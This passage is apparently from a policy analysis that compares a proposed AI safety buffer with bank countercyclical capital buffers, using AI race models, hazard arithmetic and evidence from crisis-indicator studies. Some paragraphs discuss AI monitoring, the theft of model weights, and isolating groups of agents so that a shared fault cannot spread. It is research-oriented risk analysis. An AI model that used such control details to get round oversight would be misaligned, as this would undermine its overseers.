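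The harmful effect outweighs the helpful one only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous than leaving each side to guess if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below. At that threshold, a team that gives up a tenth of the safety scale against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. The worry about a public indicator is therefore strongest if a small lead at some milestone, such as automating AI research, would decide who stays ahead.

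### When rivals can respond to each other

In these models each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, whereas real labs can watch each other for years and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a steady speed g. The firms' top speed is 1, which is faster than g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. Firms that "pace" stay level with the threshold, much as labs would under Pachocki's common limits.

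Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold as a single hazard rate, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing together pays better than pacing together.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

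Either outcome can last when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

So competition does not always weaken safeguards. Firms can hold back without a regulator if the danger is large enough and they expect to share it. The model also implies that safeguards that make fast development less dangerous without speeding up safety research could move firms from the range where pacing is stable into the range where only racing is stable.

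Transparency helps sustain pacing in this model. A firm that can hide a new model for a period L before deploying it can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. With g = 0.5, a six-month delay allows a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is intermediate, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Teams in the 2013 model use information to learn how close their rivals are, whereas firms here use it to detect that a rival has broken an understanding. The prospect of a renewed race deters such breaches.

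In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never restart, and its rival may learn of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, neither firm has a reason to stop first, and both may race until disaster is certain. A short enough delay solves this problem, but shortening it only partway can make things worse. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped early may wait instead.

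What an AI authority publishes therefore matters as much as whether it publishes. Promptly publishing evidence that a particular lab has exceeded an agreed limit supports restraint. Publishing a ranking with no agreement behind it gives labs the knowledge that Armstrong and colleagues warn about, but no way to use it to restrain each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind drove unsafe choices. Theory suggests that this effect depends on who is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless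 it catches up with the leader. If labs behave like the experiment's participants, a buffer that tightens mainly for the most advanced models could miss the developers with the strongest motive to neglect safety.

### Racing around a safety requirement

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to testing a safety requirement. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes the main parameter values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which labs at full speed take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

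Gan asks how large a cut in the industry's total hazard would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate of 0.25% is multiplied by N because each lab bears the whole loss from its own delay but only one Nth of the danger its speed creates. With three labs, this comes to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

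A rule setting one speed for all three labs would require a cut of only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground to another. Under that rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If one lab alone slows to that pace, the chance falls only to 57%.

Labs can offset part of the benefit of a higher safety requirement by speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, when every lab's share of computing power for safety research rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. An AI safety buffer that required more safety work without restricting speed would lose part of its effect in the same way.

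These numbers are illustrative, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then set the strength of the contest to match. The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, so labs lose nothing by diverting computing power from them, and the model probably exaggerates how far labs would offset a requirement. Each lab keeps the same shares throughout, so the model can't be used to test a requirement that moves.

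### From an externality to a moving rule

The danger that each lab imposes on the others is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the one who causes it. Gan counts only the labs' losses, but the public would bear losses too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats weak incentives to prevent harm to third parties as a market failure.

Macroprudential rules have the same justification. Suppose that an extra $100 of capital costs a bank $5 a year but reduces expected annual losses by $3 for that bank and by $4 for other banks, which would be hurt by its forced sales. The capital is worth $7 a year to the banks as a group, but the bank counts only its own $3 and won't hold the capital unless a regulator requires it to. A lab deciding how much to spend on isolating a model has the same incentive to spend too little if others would suffer most of the damage.

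An externality justifies a requirement, but not necessarily one that changes over time. A fixed rule could correct the externality if its size stayed the same. A moving rule has an advantage only if the harm to others, or the cost of preventing it, changes in a way that the authority can recognise.

Economists disagree about whether bank capital requirements pass that test. Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, a working paper from the University of Nottingham, describe a literature whose conclusions run from helpful to damaging. At the damaging end they cite Canzoneri, Diba, Guerrieri and Mishin, whose 2023 paper has the title *A Static Capital Buffer is Hard To Beat*. To make results comparable, they put the same rule into 12 models of the economy:

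requirement = normal requirement × (credit-to-output ratio / normal ratio)^φ

The requirement is fixed at φ = 0 and responds more strongly to credit as φ rises. If the normal requirement is 8% and the credit ratio is 10% above normal, φ = 1 gives 8.8% and φ = 10 gives about 20.7%. For each model, the paper searches for the φ that best limits swings in credit, output and the requirement itself, under five different weightings of these aims.

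Whatever the weighting, the best φ was 0 (a fixed rule) in one model and 10 (the strongest response tested) in another. With equal weights, φ = 10 made the outcome in the first model 7,833% worse than the best available, and a fixed rule made the outcome in the second 1,318% worse.

Hecker and colleagues then looked for the single φ with the best average result across all 12 models. It was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the weighting. In the example above, a φ in this range would raise the requirement from 8% to between 8.1% and 8.3%. Using this cautious rule instead of the best one for each model worsened the overall outcome by 6% to 41%. The best common response became weaker as they added models.

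With equal weights, the cautious rule beat a fixed requirement in ten of the models, tied in one and lost in one. In seven of those ten, the improvement was less than five percentage points, measured against the best result possible in that model. The largest gains came in the two models with two countries each.

The comparison also leaves out some of the evidence for fixed rules. All 12 models use an approximation that works best for small movements around normal conditions. Hecker and colleagues excluded models that need other methods, including the one by Canzoneri and colleagues. Crises involve large movements, so the comparison is more informative about ordinary credit cycles than about the crises that banks hold buffers for. For AI, where there is even less agreement on how a race turns into harm, the result supports a strong fixed minimum with a small moving layer on top.

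### Events that nobody can undo

A banking crisis leaves the authority time to act, and economies recover. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that responding is useless against an irreversible event. The two Federal Reserve researchers study a large group of AI agents built on one underlying model, so that a single fault can reach all of them. Leaving aside harm specific to individual agents, they calculate the average catastrophic harm in the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%, as

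g × θ × (1 − p) × Λ / (1 − τ).

Here g is the share of agents exposed to the common fault, θ is the size of the harm, p is the strength of prevention, Λ is the rate at which the event occurs, and 1 − τ is the share of outcomes that count as the worst. Prevention means removing an agent's ability to take the catastrophic action. The formula does not depend on the number of agents, so a larger group does not dilute the risk. It also does not depend on reviewing agents' actions or being able to reverse them.

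A constant hazard rate shows the reasoning more simply. If an irreversible event has a hazard of λ a year, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − e^(−λT).

At λ = 2%, the chance is 18% over ten years and 63% over fifty, and it approaches certainty over time. Monitoring that cannot stop the event leaves λ, and therefore these chances, unchanged. A lower constant rate, such as 1%, delays the event on average, but over an unlimited future it still happens eventually. The chance stays below 100% forever only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite.

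Over a finite period, temporary tightening helps if it lowers the hazard. Suppose a decade has three surge years, each with a hazard of 4%, and seven quiet years, each with a hazard of 1%. Society will accept either safeguards that halve the hazard for three years or weaker ones that cut it by 15% in all ten.

| Safeguards | Total hazard | Chance of the event in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 17.3% |
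| 15% cut every year | 0.162 | 14.9% |
| Hazard halved in the three surge years | 0.130 | 12.2% |
| Hazard halved in three quiet years | 0.175 | 16.1% |

The moving requirement does better than the fixed one if the indicator correctly identifies surge years, and worse if it selects quiet ones instead. If the indicator is no better than chance, the two requirements do about equally well on average. These results assume that hazard is higher in a surge. That is the central claim behind an AI safety buffer, and this arithmetic cannot provide evidence for it.

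The argument against monitoring depends on Nagaraj and Lee's explicit assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This assumption fits actions that take effect at once, but it fits less well when the harm unfolds over hours. For example, a monitor could cut the connection while someone is copying a model's weights out of a data centre. In that case, monitoring lowers the hazard of a completed theft, and tightening it during a surge would help.

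Isolation works even under their assumption, because it reduces the number of agents a fault can reach. Suppose each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, so an incident keeps growing. If an operator splits the agents into two unconnected groups, the average in their model falls to 0.75 and the incident dies out. In Mehta's example, cutting Model X's link to its lab's production pipeline is a safeguard of this type.

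A waiting period belongs in an AI safety buffer only if labs or their evaluators use the time to make the next model safer. In Gan's model, delay lowers the hazard only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research, at the normal rate, reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If Gan removes the progress from safety research, going slower only lengthens the time that labs spend running dangerous models, and even a rule common to all labs would not slow them down.

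## How well warning indicators predicted banking crises

A safeguard that moves with an indicator does better than a fixed one only if the indicator identifies the dangerous years. Economists can test this for banks because many countries have had banking crises and have decades of records on credit and prices. In early tests, the credit-to-GDP gap, the starting indicator for the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), predicted crises better than the other indicators tested, but newer indicators have since done better in Europe.

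### How a test works

To test a warning indicator, a researcher collects data for a group of countries, known as a panel, and lists the dates on which their banking crises began. The researcher then chooses a threshold for the indicator and a prediction window, such as three years. The indicator gives a signal whenever it is above the threshold. A signal is correct if a crisis begins within the window and a false alarm if none does. A crisis is missed if there was no signal in the window before it.

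Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, ran the main test of this kind. They covered 36 countries, in some cases from 1960, and identified 49 crises, 36 of which had enough earlier data to calculate the credit gap. They used a three-year window and ignored signals in the first two years of a crisis, since nobody needs a warning of a crisis that has already begun. The gap gave these results:

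| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises caught | False alarms, as a share of quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 12 | 53% | 8% |

Under the Basel formula, the buffer starts at a gap of 2 points and is full at 10. The formula would therefore have required at least some buffer before 32 of the 36 crises and a full one before 24. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more crises, and no threshold avoids both errors. An AI authority would likewise have to decide whether it would rather miss more surges or tighten safeguards unnecessarily more often.

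A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of crises an indicator catches against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a reading taken before a crisis is higher than one taken in a quiet period. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, prefer this measure because it doesn't depend on how much an authority minds false alarms compared with missed crises, which is hard to quantify.

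### The case for the credit gap

To compare indicators, Drehmann and colleagues required each one to catch at least two-thirds of crises. They divided its false-alarm rate by its catch rate to get a noise-to-signal ratio, where lower is better. At a threshold of 10, the credit gap has a false-alarm rate of 11% and a catch rate of 67%, which gives a ratio of 16%.

| Indicator | Crises in the test | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
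|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 36 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 39 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Property price growth | 25 | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Credit growth | 45 | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| GDP growth | 40 | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Bank profits | 28 | 71% | 57% | 79% |

Measures of debt and property prices predicted banking crises best, while measures of bank or economic performance predicted them badly. Bank profits hardly changed in the run-up to a crisis. Market measures of credit risk, such as the interest premium on corporate bonds, were also low and stable before crises, so they did not reflect how much risk had built up. By analogy, a period with few AI incidents would be weak evidence about how fragile the industry had become.

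The scoring is generous because a crisis counts as predicted if the signal was on at any time in the three years before it. A signal that switched on at random in 11% of quarters would be on at some point in about three-quarters of three-year periods. The credit gap benefits much less from the long window than a random signal would, because it moves slowly and tends to stay on one side of a threshold for years. When Drehmann and colleagues shortened the window to one year, the gap's scores fell only moderately, and it was still the best single indicator.

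Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, calculating a separate AUC for each number of quarters before a crisis. The credit gap performed best from five to two years ahead. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, performed best. An earlier paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), had also ranked these two above the other candidates, using criteria that included timing and stability. A signal that comes too late or keeps reversing is hard to act on. An AI authority might likewise need a slow indicator for the build-up and a faster one for the last stage.

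The gap's record is weaker in emerging economies. In a larger panel of 53 countries, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that it still predicted crises better than chance there, but only barely at horizons beyond three years. They attribute this to the small number of crises in that part of the sample, which was no more than ten. Another possible reason is that credit in these countries is growing quickly from a low base, which looks the same as a boom. AI capability is also growing quickly from a low base, so a surge index might not reliably distinguish danger from ordinary development either.

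### What a signal is worth

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if crises are rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 4% of country-years come shortly before a crisis, and that an indicator gives a signal in 70% of those years and in 20% of all other years. Out of 1,000 country-years:

- 40 come before a crisis, and the indicator gives a signal in 28 of them;
- 960 do not, and the indicator gives a signal in 192 of them.

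Of the 220 signals, 28 are correct, so the chance of a crisis after a signal is about 13%. Without a signal, the chance is 12 in 780, or about 1.5%.

An authority that raised the buffer at every signal would raise it about eight times for each pre-crisis year it prepared for. If each increase costs the same, this is still worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a pre-crisis year is more than about eight times that cost. A signal of this quality would justify a cheap precaution but probably not an expensive one.

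The result depends heavily on how common crises are. With the same indicator:

| Share of years that come before a crisis | Chance of a crisis after a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 20% | 47% |

For banks, we can estimate the first column roughly from history, since a country in Drehmann and colleagues' sample had a crisis about once every 20 to 25 years. Nobody has such a figure for AI, so even if an authority knew an AI indicator's error rates, it would not know whether a signal meant a 3% or a 47% chance of serious harm.

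### Readings that change later

The credit gap's trend changes as new data come in, so a quarter that looked like a boom at the time may look normal a few years later. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) measured the size of these revisions in the United States. They calculated the gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010 using only the data available at the time, and then using all the data up to the end of 2010.

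The revisions were about as large as the gap. Nearly all of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend, and little from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. The trend is least certain at the end of a series, which is the part officials have to use. Edge and Meisenzahl also tried other ways of estimating the trend, and with most of them the early and final estimates of the gap had opposite signs in 25% to 40% of quarters.

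In some quarters, the gap as calculated at the time was in the top tenth of its readings so far. With the full data, at most 40% of those quarters still ranked that high, whichever trend was used. Several methods would have triggered a buffer in late 2001 and mid-2003, although the final figures showed no unusual boom. If regulators had raised requirements by two percentage points in 2003 and banks had wanted another point as a margin, US banks would have been about $67 billion short of capital while the economy was recovering from a recession.

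Drehmann and colleagues call this criticism misleading. They reply that officials can never use future data, and that the gap is meant to warn of crises, whether or not later data confirm the size of a boom. They repeated their test with trends calculated from the full data, including future data. Across all 36 crises, the noise-to-signal ratio was slightly worse with future data, at 17% instead of 16%. In a smaller sample of 18 crises, it improved from 15% to 10%. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis later found that future data improved the warnings only at less than a year ahead, which is too late for banks to raise capital.

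The reply is convincing about prediction. The US alarm of 2003 may have been early rather than wrong, since it came about four years before the crisis of 2007, though it counts as false under a three-year window. But revisions still make the buffer harder to defend in public. An authority that had raised requirements in 2001 would have found a few years later that its revised indicator no longer showed a boom in that year. An AI authority should expect the same and keep a record of its indicator as first published, because those are the readings it had to act on.

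### Signals during recessions

The credit-to-GDP gap can widen in a recession. Repullo and Saurina (2011) therefore argue in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* that a buffer that followed the gap mechanically would tighten in bad times and loosen in good ones, which is the procyclical behaviour it is supposed to correct. Between 1986 and 2009, the gap moved against GDP growth in six of the seven large economies they studied, the exception being the United States, and the average correlation was −0.21. In Britain the gap peaked at 31.4 points in 2008. They propose adjusting minimum capital requirements according to GDP growth instead.

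Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that most of the conflict arises when the gap would not be used to set the buffer. Across 53 countries, they found a correlation of only −0.08. They also excluded periods when the gap was too small to call for a buffer, and the two years after each crisis, when the authority should already have released the buffer. With these excluded, the correlation was 0.02, statistically no different from zero.

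They also disagree with Repullo and Saurina about the buffer's purpose, which they say is to protect banks against the cycle of credit and property prices. This cycle is longer than the business cycle and often doesn't move with it. In more than half of the recessions that Drehmann and colleagues examined, inflation-adjusted credit was still growing. GDP growth also predicts crises poorly, giving false alarms in more than half of quiet quarters (see the table of indicators).

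This settles most of the dispute in the gap's favour, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that the gap has sometimes pointed to a higher buffer in the middle of a recession. One proposed fix is to divide credit by average GDP over five years instead of current GDP. This would reduce wrong signals in recessions, but they found that it also made the gap slightly worse at predicting crises. An AI indicator built as a ratio, such as computing power relative to safety staff, could mislead in the same way by rising when its denominator falls.

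### The trouble with the trend

The economist James Hamilton objects that the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which estimates the trend, can create patterns that are not in the data and behaves inconsistently at the ends of a series, and that economists often set its smoothing parameter too high. He proposes forecasting the series from its own past values with a simple regression and treating the forecast error as the gap. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman tested that alternative in 2018 and found that it did no better. *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, by Döme and Sigmund (2025), covers both sides of the exchange.

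Hamilton's main concern is whether the filter describes a real cycle, while Drehmann and Yetman ask whether it gives useful warnings, which it can do even if it fails Hamilton's test. The choice of smoothing parameter does affect the warnings. Drehmann and colleagues got a noise-to-signal ratio of 30% with 1,600, the value economists normally use for business cycles, and 16% with the Basel value of 400,000. A much simpler trend, a straight line fitted to the previous 15 years, still did fairly well at 22%. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017), in *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, re-examined the framework with data from 34 countries and proposed an approach based on credit growth instead.

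The trend also depends on where the data begin. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis generated 100 artificial credit series and calculated each gap twice, the second time leaving out the first five years. Ten years later, the two gaps typically differed by less than half a point, but in many of the series they still differed by as much as 4 points. The differences were largest when the data started near the top or bottom of a cycle. In most cases both gaps gave the same buffer after ten years, which supports the usual advice to collect at least ten years of data before relying on the gap. An index of AI agents' capabilities would begin with far less data than that, starting in the middle of a boom.

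A third fault is that the trend gradually rises to reflect a long boom, so the gap shrinks even if credit stays high. In the Netherlands the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 and then stopped four years before the 2008 crisis, although foreign lending also contributed to that crisis. Once credit growth slows, the trend can keep rising for years and leave the gap far below zero.

The gap can fall far below zero, as it has in Austria. In September 2025 Austrian credit was 139.1% of GDP, 16.6 points below its trend of 155.7%, according to *Details about the Countercyclical Capital Buffer (CCyB)*, a page by the country's financial regulator, the FMA. Even if the trend stood still, the ratio of credit to GDP would have to rise by about 13% before the gap reached 2 points, the formula's threshold for requiring a buffer. The European Central Bank's *Risk Dashboard data* give a similar gap of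 −16.2 points in mid-2024, so this was not a brief dip.

Austria's regulator concluded that the credit-to-GDP gap was "not optimal" for identifying risk from credit booms, and since October 2025 it has used a method with 16 indicators. Only two of them had reached critical levels at its latest assessment, so a buffer was not warranted under the broader method either, and the negative gap does not prove that Austria had a hidden boom. But with the gap negative, a new boom could go on for years before the gap became positive. A trend that adjusts slowly would cause the same problem in AI, because further rapid gains would look normal after a long surge.

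### Combining several indicators

Researchers at the European Central Bank built an indicator that avoids the filter. Lang, Izzo and colleagues, in *Anticipating the bust*, combined measures of credit, property prices, other asset prices and trade with the rest of the world. In *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018) explain how it works. For each of six measures they subtract the median across countries and years and divide by the standard deviation, so that all six are on the same scale. The indicator is a weighted average of the results, with weights that best separate pre-crisis periods from others:

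| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Two-year change in bank credit relative to GDP | 36% |
| Current account balance (a larger deficit counts as more risk) | 20% |
| Three-year change in house prices relative to income | 17% |
| Three-year growth in share prices | 17% |
| Two-year change in the debt service ratio | 5% |
| Two-year growth in total credit | 5% |

Detken and colleagues tested a weighted indicator made of six measures on the euro area, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom, to see how well it predicted crises from three years to just over one year ahead. For crises with domestic causes, its AUC was 0.88. One of the measures, the two-year change in bank credit relative to GDP, reached 0.84 by itself, so the other five added fairly little. The debt service ratio received a weight of 5%, the lowest the method allowed, perhaps because the other measures already contained most of its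 information.

A second version adds each country's exposure to booms abroad through its banks' foreign loans. Across all systemic crises, it had an AUC of about 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the credit gap. The exposure measure matters most for countries such as Germany, where domestic risks looked low before 2008 while German banks were lending more to booming countries. AI labs also share weaknesses across borders, so an index that covers only one country would miss some of the risks it faces.

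The combined indicator also gives some indication of how severe a crisis will be. Among 19 domestic crises, those preceded by higher readings tended to have larger falls in GDP. In a separate calculation for the version with foreign exposures, Detken and colleagues found that a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with GDP growth about 4 percentage points lower three to four years later. This helps in setting the size of a buffer, which has to match the losses it may need to absorb. A designer of an AI index would also want it to indicate severity, since the level of safeguards should depend on how much harm is possible as well as how likely it is.

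National central banks have reached similar conclusions. In *Constructing a composite indicator to assess cyclical systemic risks*, Koponen (2024) found that a combined indicator for Finland had an AUC of 0.76. Dropping the credit gap made almost no difference because the other measures overlapped with it, but a measure of the country's external balance was essential. In *A composite indicator of systemic risk related to the Italian financial cycle*, Moller (2026) found that a combined indicator gave early warning of financial distress beyond what the credit gap provided. An AI authority would be safer with several different measures than with one, provided they do not all depend on the same benchmark scores.

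### Predicting crises that had not happened yet

An indicator can look good because researchers chose it to fit the same crises they tested it on. According to *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, early warning models often failed on new crises because researchers had fitted them to particular episodes, such as the Asian crisis of 1997, and selected the indicators after those crises had happened. A fairer "out of sample" test uses crises that played no part in the design.

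The credit gap has partly passed a test on events that came after it was proposed. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe described it as a warning indicator in 2002, using the same smoothing parameter that the Basel Committee later adopted. The global financial crisis began in 2007, and studies that include it have confirmed their finding. The crisis doesn't test the thresholds of 2 and 10 points in the same way, because the Committee set them in 2010, already knowing what had happened.

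Detken and colleagues tested their combined indicator quarter by quarter from 2000, using only data up to each date. It scored 0.52, against 0.38 for the best single measure, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than ignoring the indicator. But they had used the same exercise to help select the measures, so the test was not fully independent. Only five of the 19 domestic crises came before the global financial crisis, so the score rests mainly on a single wave of crises.

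More recent work has not removed this weakness. Döme and Sigmund applied the Basel formula to European banks before the global financial crisis and calculated that by 2006 it would have required about €289 billion of extra capital. EU governments spent about €240 billion on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. The comparison shows that the formula could have produced a usefully large buffer, but it tests the formula on the same crisis that the Committee designed it to prevent. It also adds up capital across countries, although extra capital in one country's banks would not have covered losses in another's. Moller's indicator is newer, but it covers only one country, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that most countries have had two crises or fewer, too few for a reliable test.

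A strict test would keep the 2010 formula unchanged and score it only on crises that began later. The results would still be hard to interpret once authorities act on the signals, because if a higher buffer prevented a crisis, the test would count the signal as a false alarm. This is a version of Goodhart's law, under which a statistic becomes less informative once policy depends on it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would regard the prevented crisis as a success, but nobody could tell from the data alone whether the buffer had worked or the indicator had stopped working.

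Manipulation can also make an indicator stop working. Drehmann and colleagues favoured national figures partly because a single bank can do little to change them. AI has only a few leading labs, and each could noticeably change an index by delaying a release or withholding a test result. An AI authority could at least avoid choosing its indicator in hindsight by publishing the index and its thresholds before the events that will test them.

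### Dozens of crises against none

The tests cover at most 36 banking crises for the credit gap and 19 for the European combined indicator. Many of these were part of the same global crisis, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent crises would. Even if all 36 were independent, catching 24 would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 80%. With only three crises, catching two would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

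Drehmann and colleagues also had a small sample for credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a bank's default, with prices for only four crises. A rule that signalled when the price was below 0.2% a year caught all four, but a rule with a limit of 0.05% caught none. They warned against relying on either result.

AI has had serious incidents, but no series of industry-wide crises from which to calculate a catch rate, a false-alarm rate or an AUC. Banking researchers could also treat each country as a separate trial, with its own credit cycle and crises. The leading AI labs sell worldwide and learn from one another's methods, so they are closer to a single trial, which began only recently. An authority could copy the structure of the Basel formula, but it would have to guess the two thresholds.

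## What raising and releasing bank buffers did to lending

A buffer can be useful even if its indicator is poor, as long as banks lend more in a bust because they have it. But banks and borrowers may find ways around the buffer, in which case it can fail even when the indicator is right. Few countries have both raised and released a countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), so some of the best evidence comes from an older Spanish tool that worked similarly.

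### Spain's automatic reserves

In 2000, Spain began to require dynamic provisions. A provision is an amount that a bank deducts from its profits to cover loan losses. Banks usually make provisions when particular loans go bad, so they make few in a boom. Spain's formula added a second amount, based on how far a bank's current provisions for bad loans were from the average over a full credit cycle. As a simplified example, suppose the average is 0.6% of loans. In a good year, when bad loans require only 0.1%, the bank adds 0.5% to a reserve. In a bad year, when they require 1.6%, it takes 1% out.

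The reserve absorbs losses much as capital does, but the formula raised and lowered the requirement automatically, so no authority had to decide whether a boom was under way.

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) measured the tool's effects in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, and a 2013 draft of the paper describes the study's design in more detail. Spain's central bank records almost every business loan above €6,000, which gave the researchers data on about 175 banks and more than 100,000 firms a year. The formula affected some banks more than others because they held different kinds of loans. Many firms borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare how two banks changed their lending to the same firm. The firm's need for credit is the same at both banks, so any difference in lending probably comes from the banks.

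Jiménez and colleagues calculated each bank's new requirement from the loans it held at the end of 1998, almost two years before the requirement took effect, because banks might have changed their loans in the meantime to reduce it.

### Spain in the boom

After 2000, Spanish banks that had to set aside more cut their lending to a given firm relative to banks that had to set aside less. The firms then borrowed elsewhere. Their total credit fell at first, but Jiménez and colleagues found no reduction after three quarters, and no effect on the firms' assets, jobs or survival. When Spain loosened the requirement slightly in 2005, the same pattern appeared in reverse.

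Spanish credit kept growing fast until 2008, and the study has no evidence that the requirement held it back. The boom might still have been larger without the reserves, because a comparison between banks would miss a slowdown common to all of them. The requirement may also have made lending a little riskier, because the banks cut credit less to firms with little capital of their own.

### Spain in the crisis

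The reserves mattered much more once the crisis began. Jiménez and colleagues found that for each additional percentage point of buffer a bank had built up, credit to its firms was 9 percentage points higher, employment at those firms was 6 points higher, and their chance of survival was 1 point higher. The effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on credit, because the employment figure was only 2.7 points in the paper's 2013 draft, while the credit figure was 10 points, close to the final one.

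Firms could no longer switch banks as they had in the boom. According to the draft, banks granted loan applications from new customers almost 30% less often than in good times. A bank with 1 percentage point less in reserve was 9.4 percentage points less likely to grant such an application.

Banks with larger reserves might have lent more steadily because they were more cautious. Jiménez and colleagues checked for this by using only the part of each bank's reserve that the formula would have predicted from its loans in 2000, and the results held.

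At the end of 2008, during the crisis, Spain also lowered the minimum reserve from 33% to 10% of the losses the formula expected in a bank's loans. This helped the banks closest to the old minimum, and credit to their customers grew 6 percentage points more than credit to other firms. But more of this credit went to small firms with little capital, whereas banks that had entered the crisis with large reserves favoured firms with good credit records. Jiménez and colleagues suspect that some of the weaker banks were gambling on risky loans to save themselves. They conclude that raising requirements for all banks in good times is better than lowering them for weak banks in bad times.

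Spanish banks' reserves were too small for the crisis that came. Provisions for loans that had already gone bad rose from less than 0.5% of credit to about 2.5% in two years, and the reserves covered about 1 percentage point of that. Miettinen and Nier (2025) note in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund paper, that the banks eventually used up their reserves. For AI, the Spanish case suggests building safeguards before they are needed and sizing them for a severe incident.

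### Switzerland's mortgage buffer

Switzerland was the first country to activate the CCyB, in 2013, and applied it only to residential mortgages. *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (Basten, 2020) studied the effect using data on how several banks responded to each household's mortgage request. As in Spain, this meant comparing how different lenders treated the same borrower.

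Basten found no sign that banks refused households outright because of the buffer. Banks that specialised in mortgages, or that had little capital to spare, raised their interest rates by 0.08 percentage points more than other banks did. On a 500,000-franc mortgage, that is 400 francs a year. These banks' mortgage lending then grew more slowly, and they rebuilt their capital. Mortgage growth in the whole market did not slow significantly, which implies that other banks made most of the loans that these banks gave up.

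Basten's figure of 0.08 points is the extra increase in mortgage rates at the most affected banks, though Miettinen and Nier cite it as the amount by which the buffer raised rates. The figure leaves out any increase common to all banks, so the total effect on borrowers could be larger.

The buffer also changed the kinds of loans banks made. Auer, Matyunina and Ongena (2022), in *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending*, compared banks with many residential mortgages to banks with few. Banks that faced larger additional requirements increased their commercial lending faster. In a 2016 version of the study, the extra lending went mainly to small firms, which also paid higher interest rates and fees. A requirement aimed at residential mortgages therefore led banks to make more commercial loans, which may have been harmless or even useful to the firms.

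Switzerland's buffer made the banking system somewhat safer, because the banks with the least capital to spare ended up with more of it and a smaller share of new mortgages. But the buffer did little to slow the mortgage boom.

### What it costs to build a buffer

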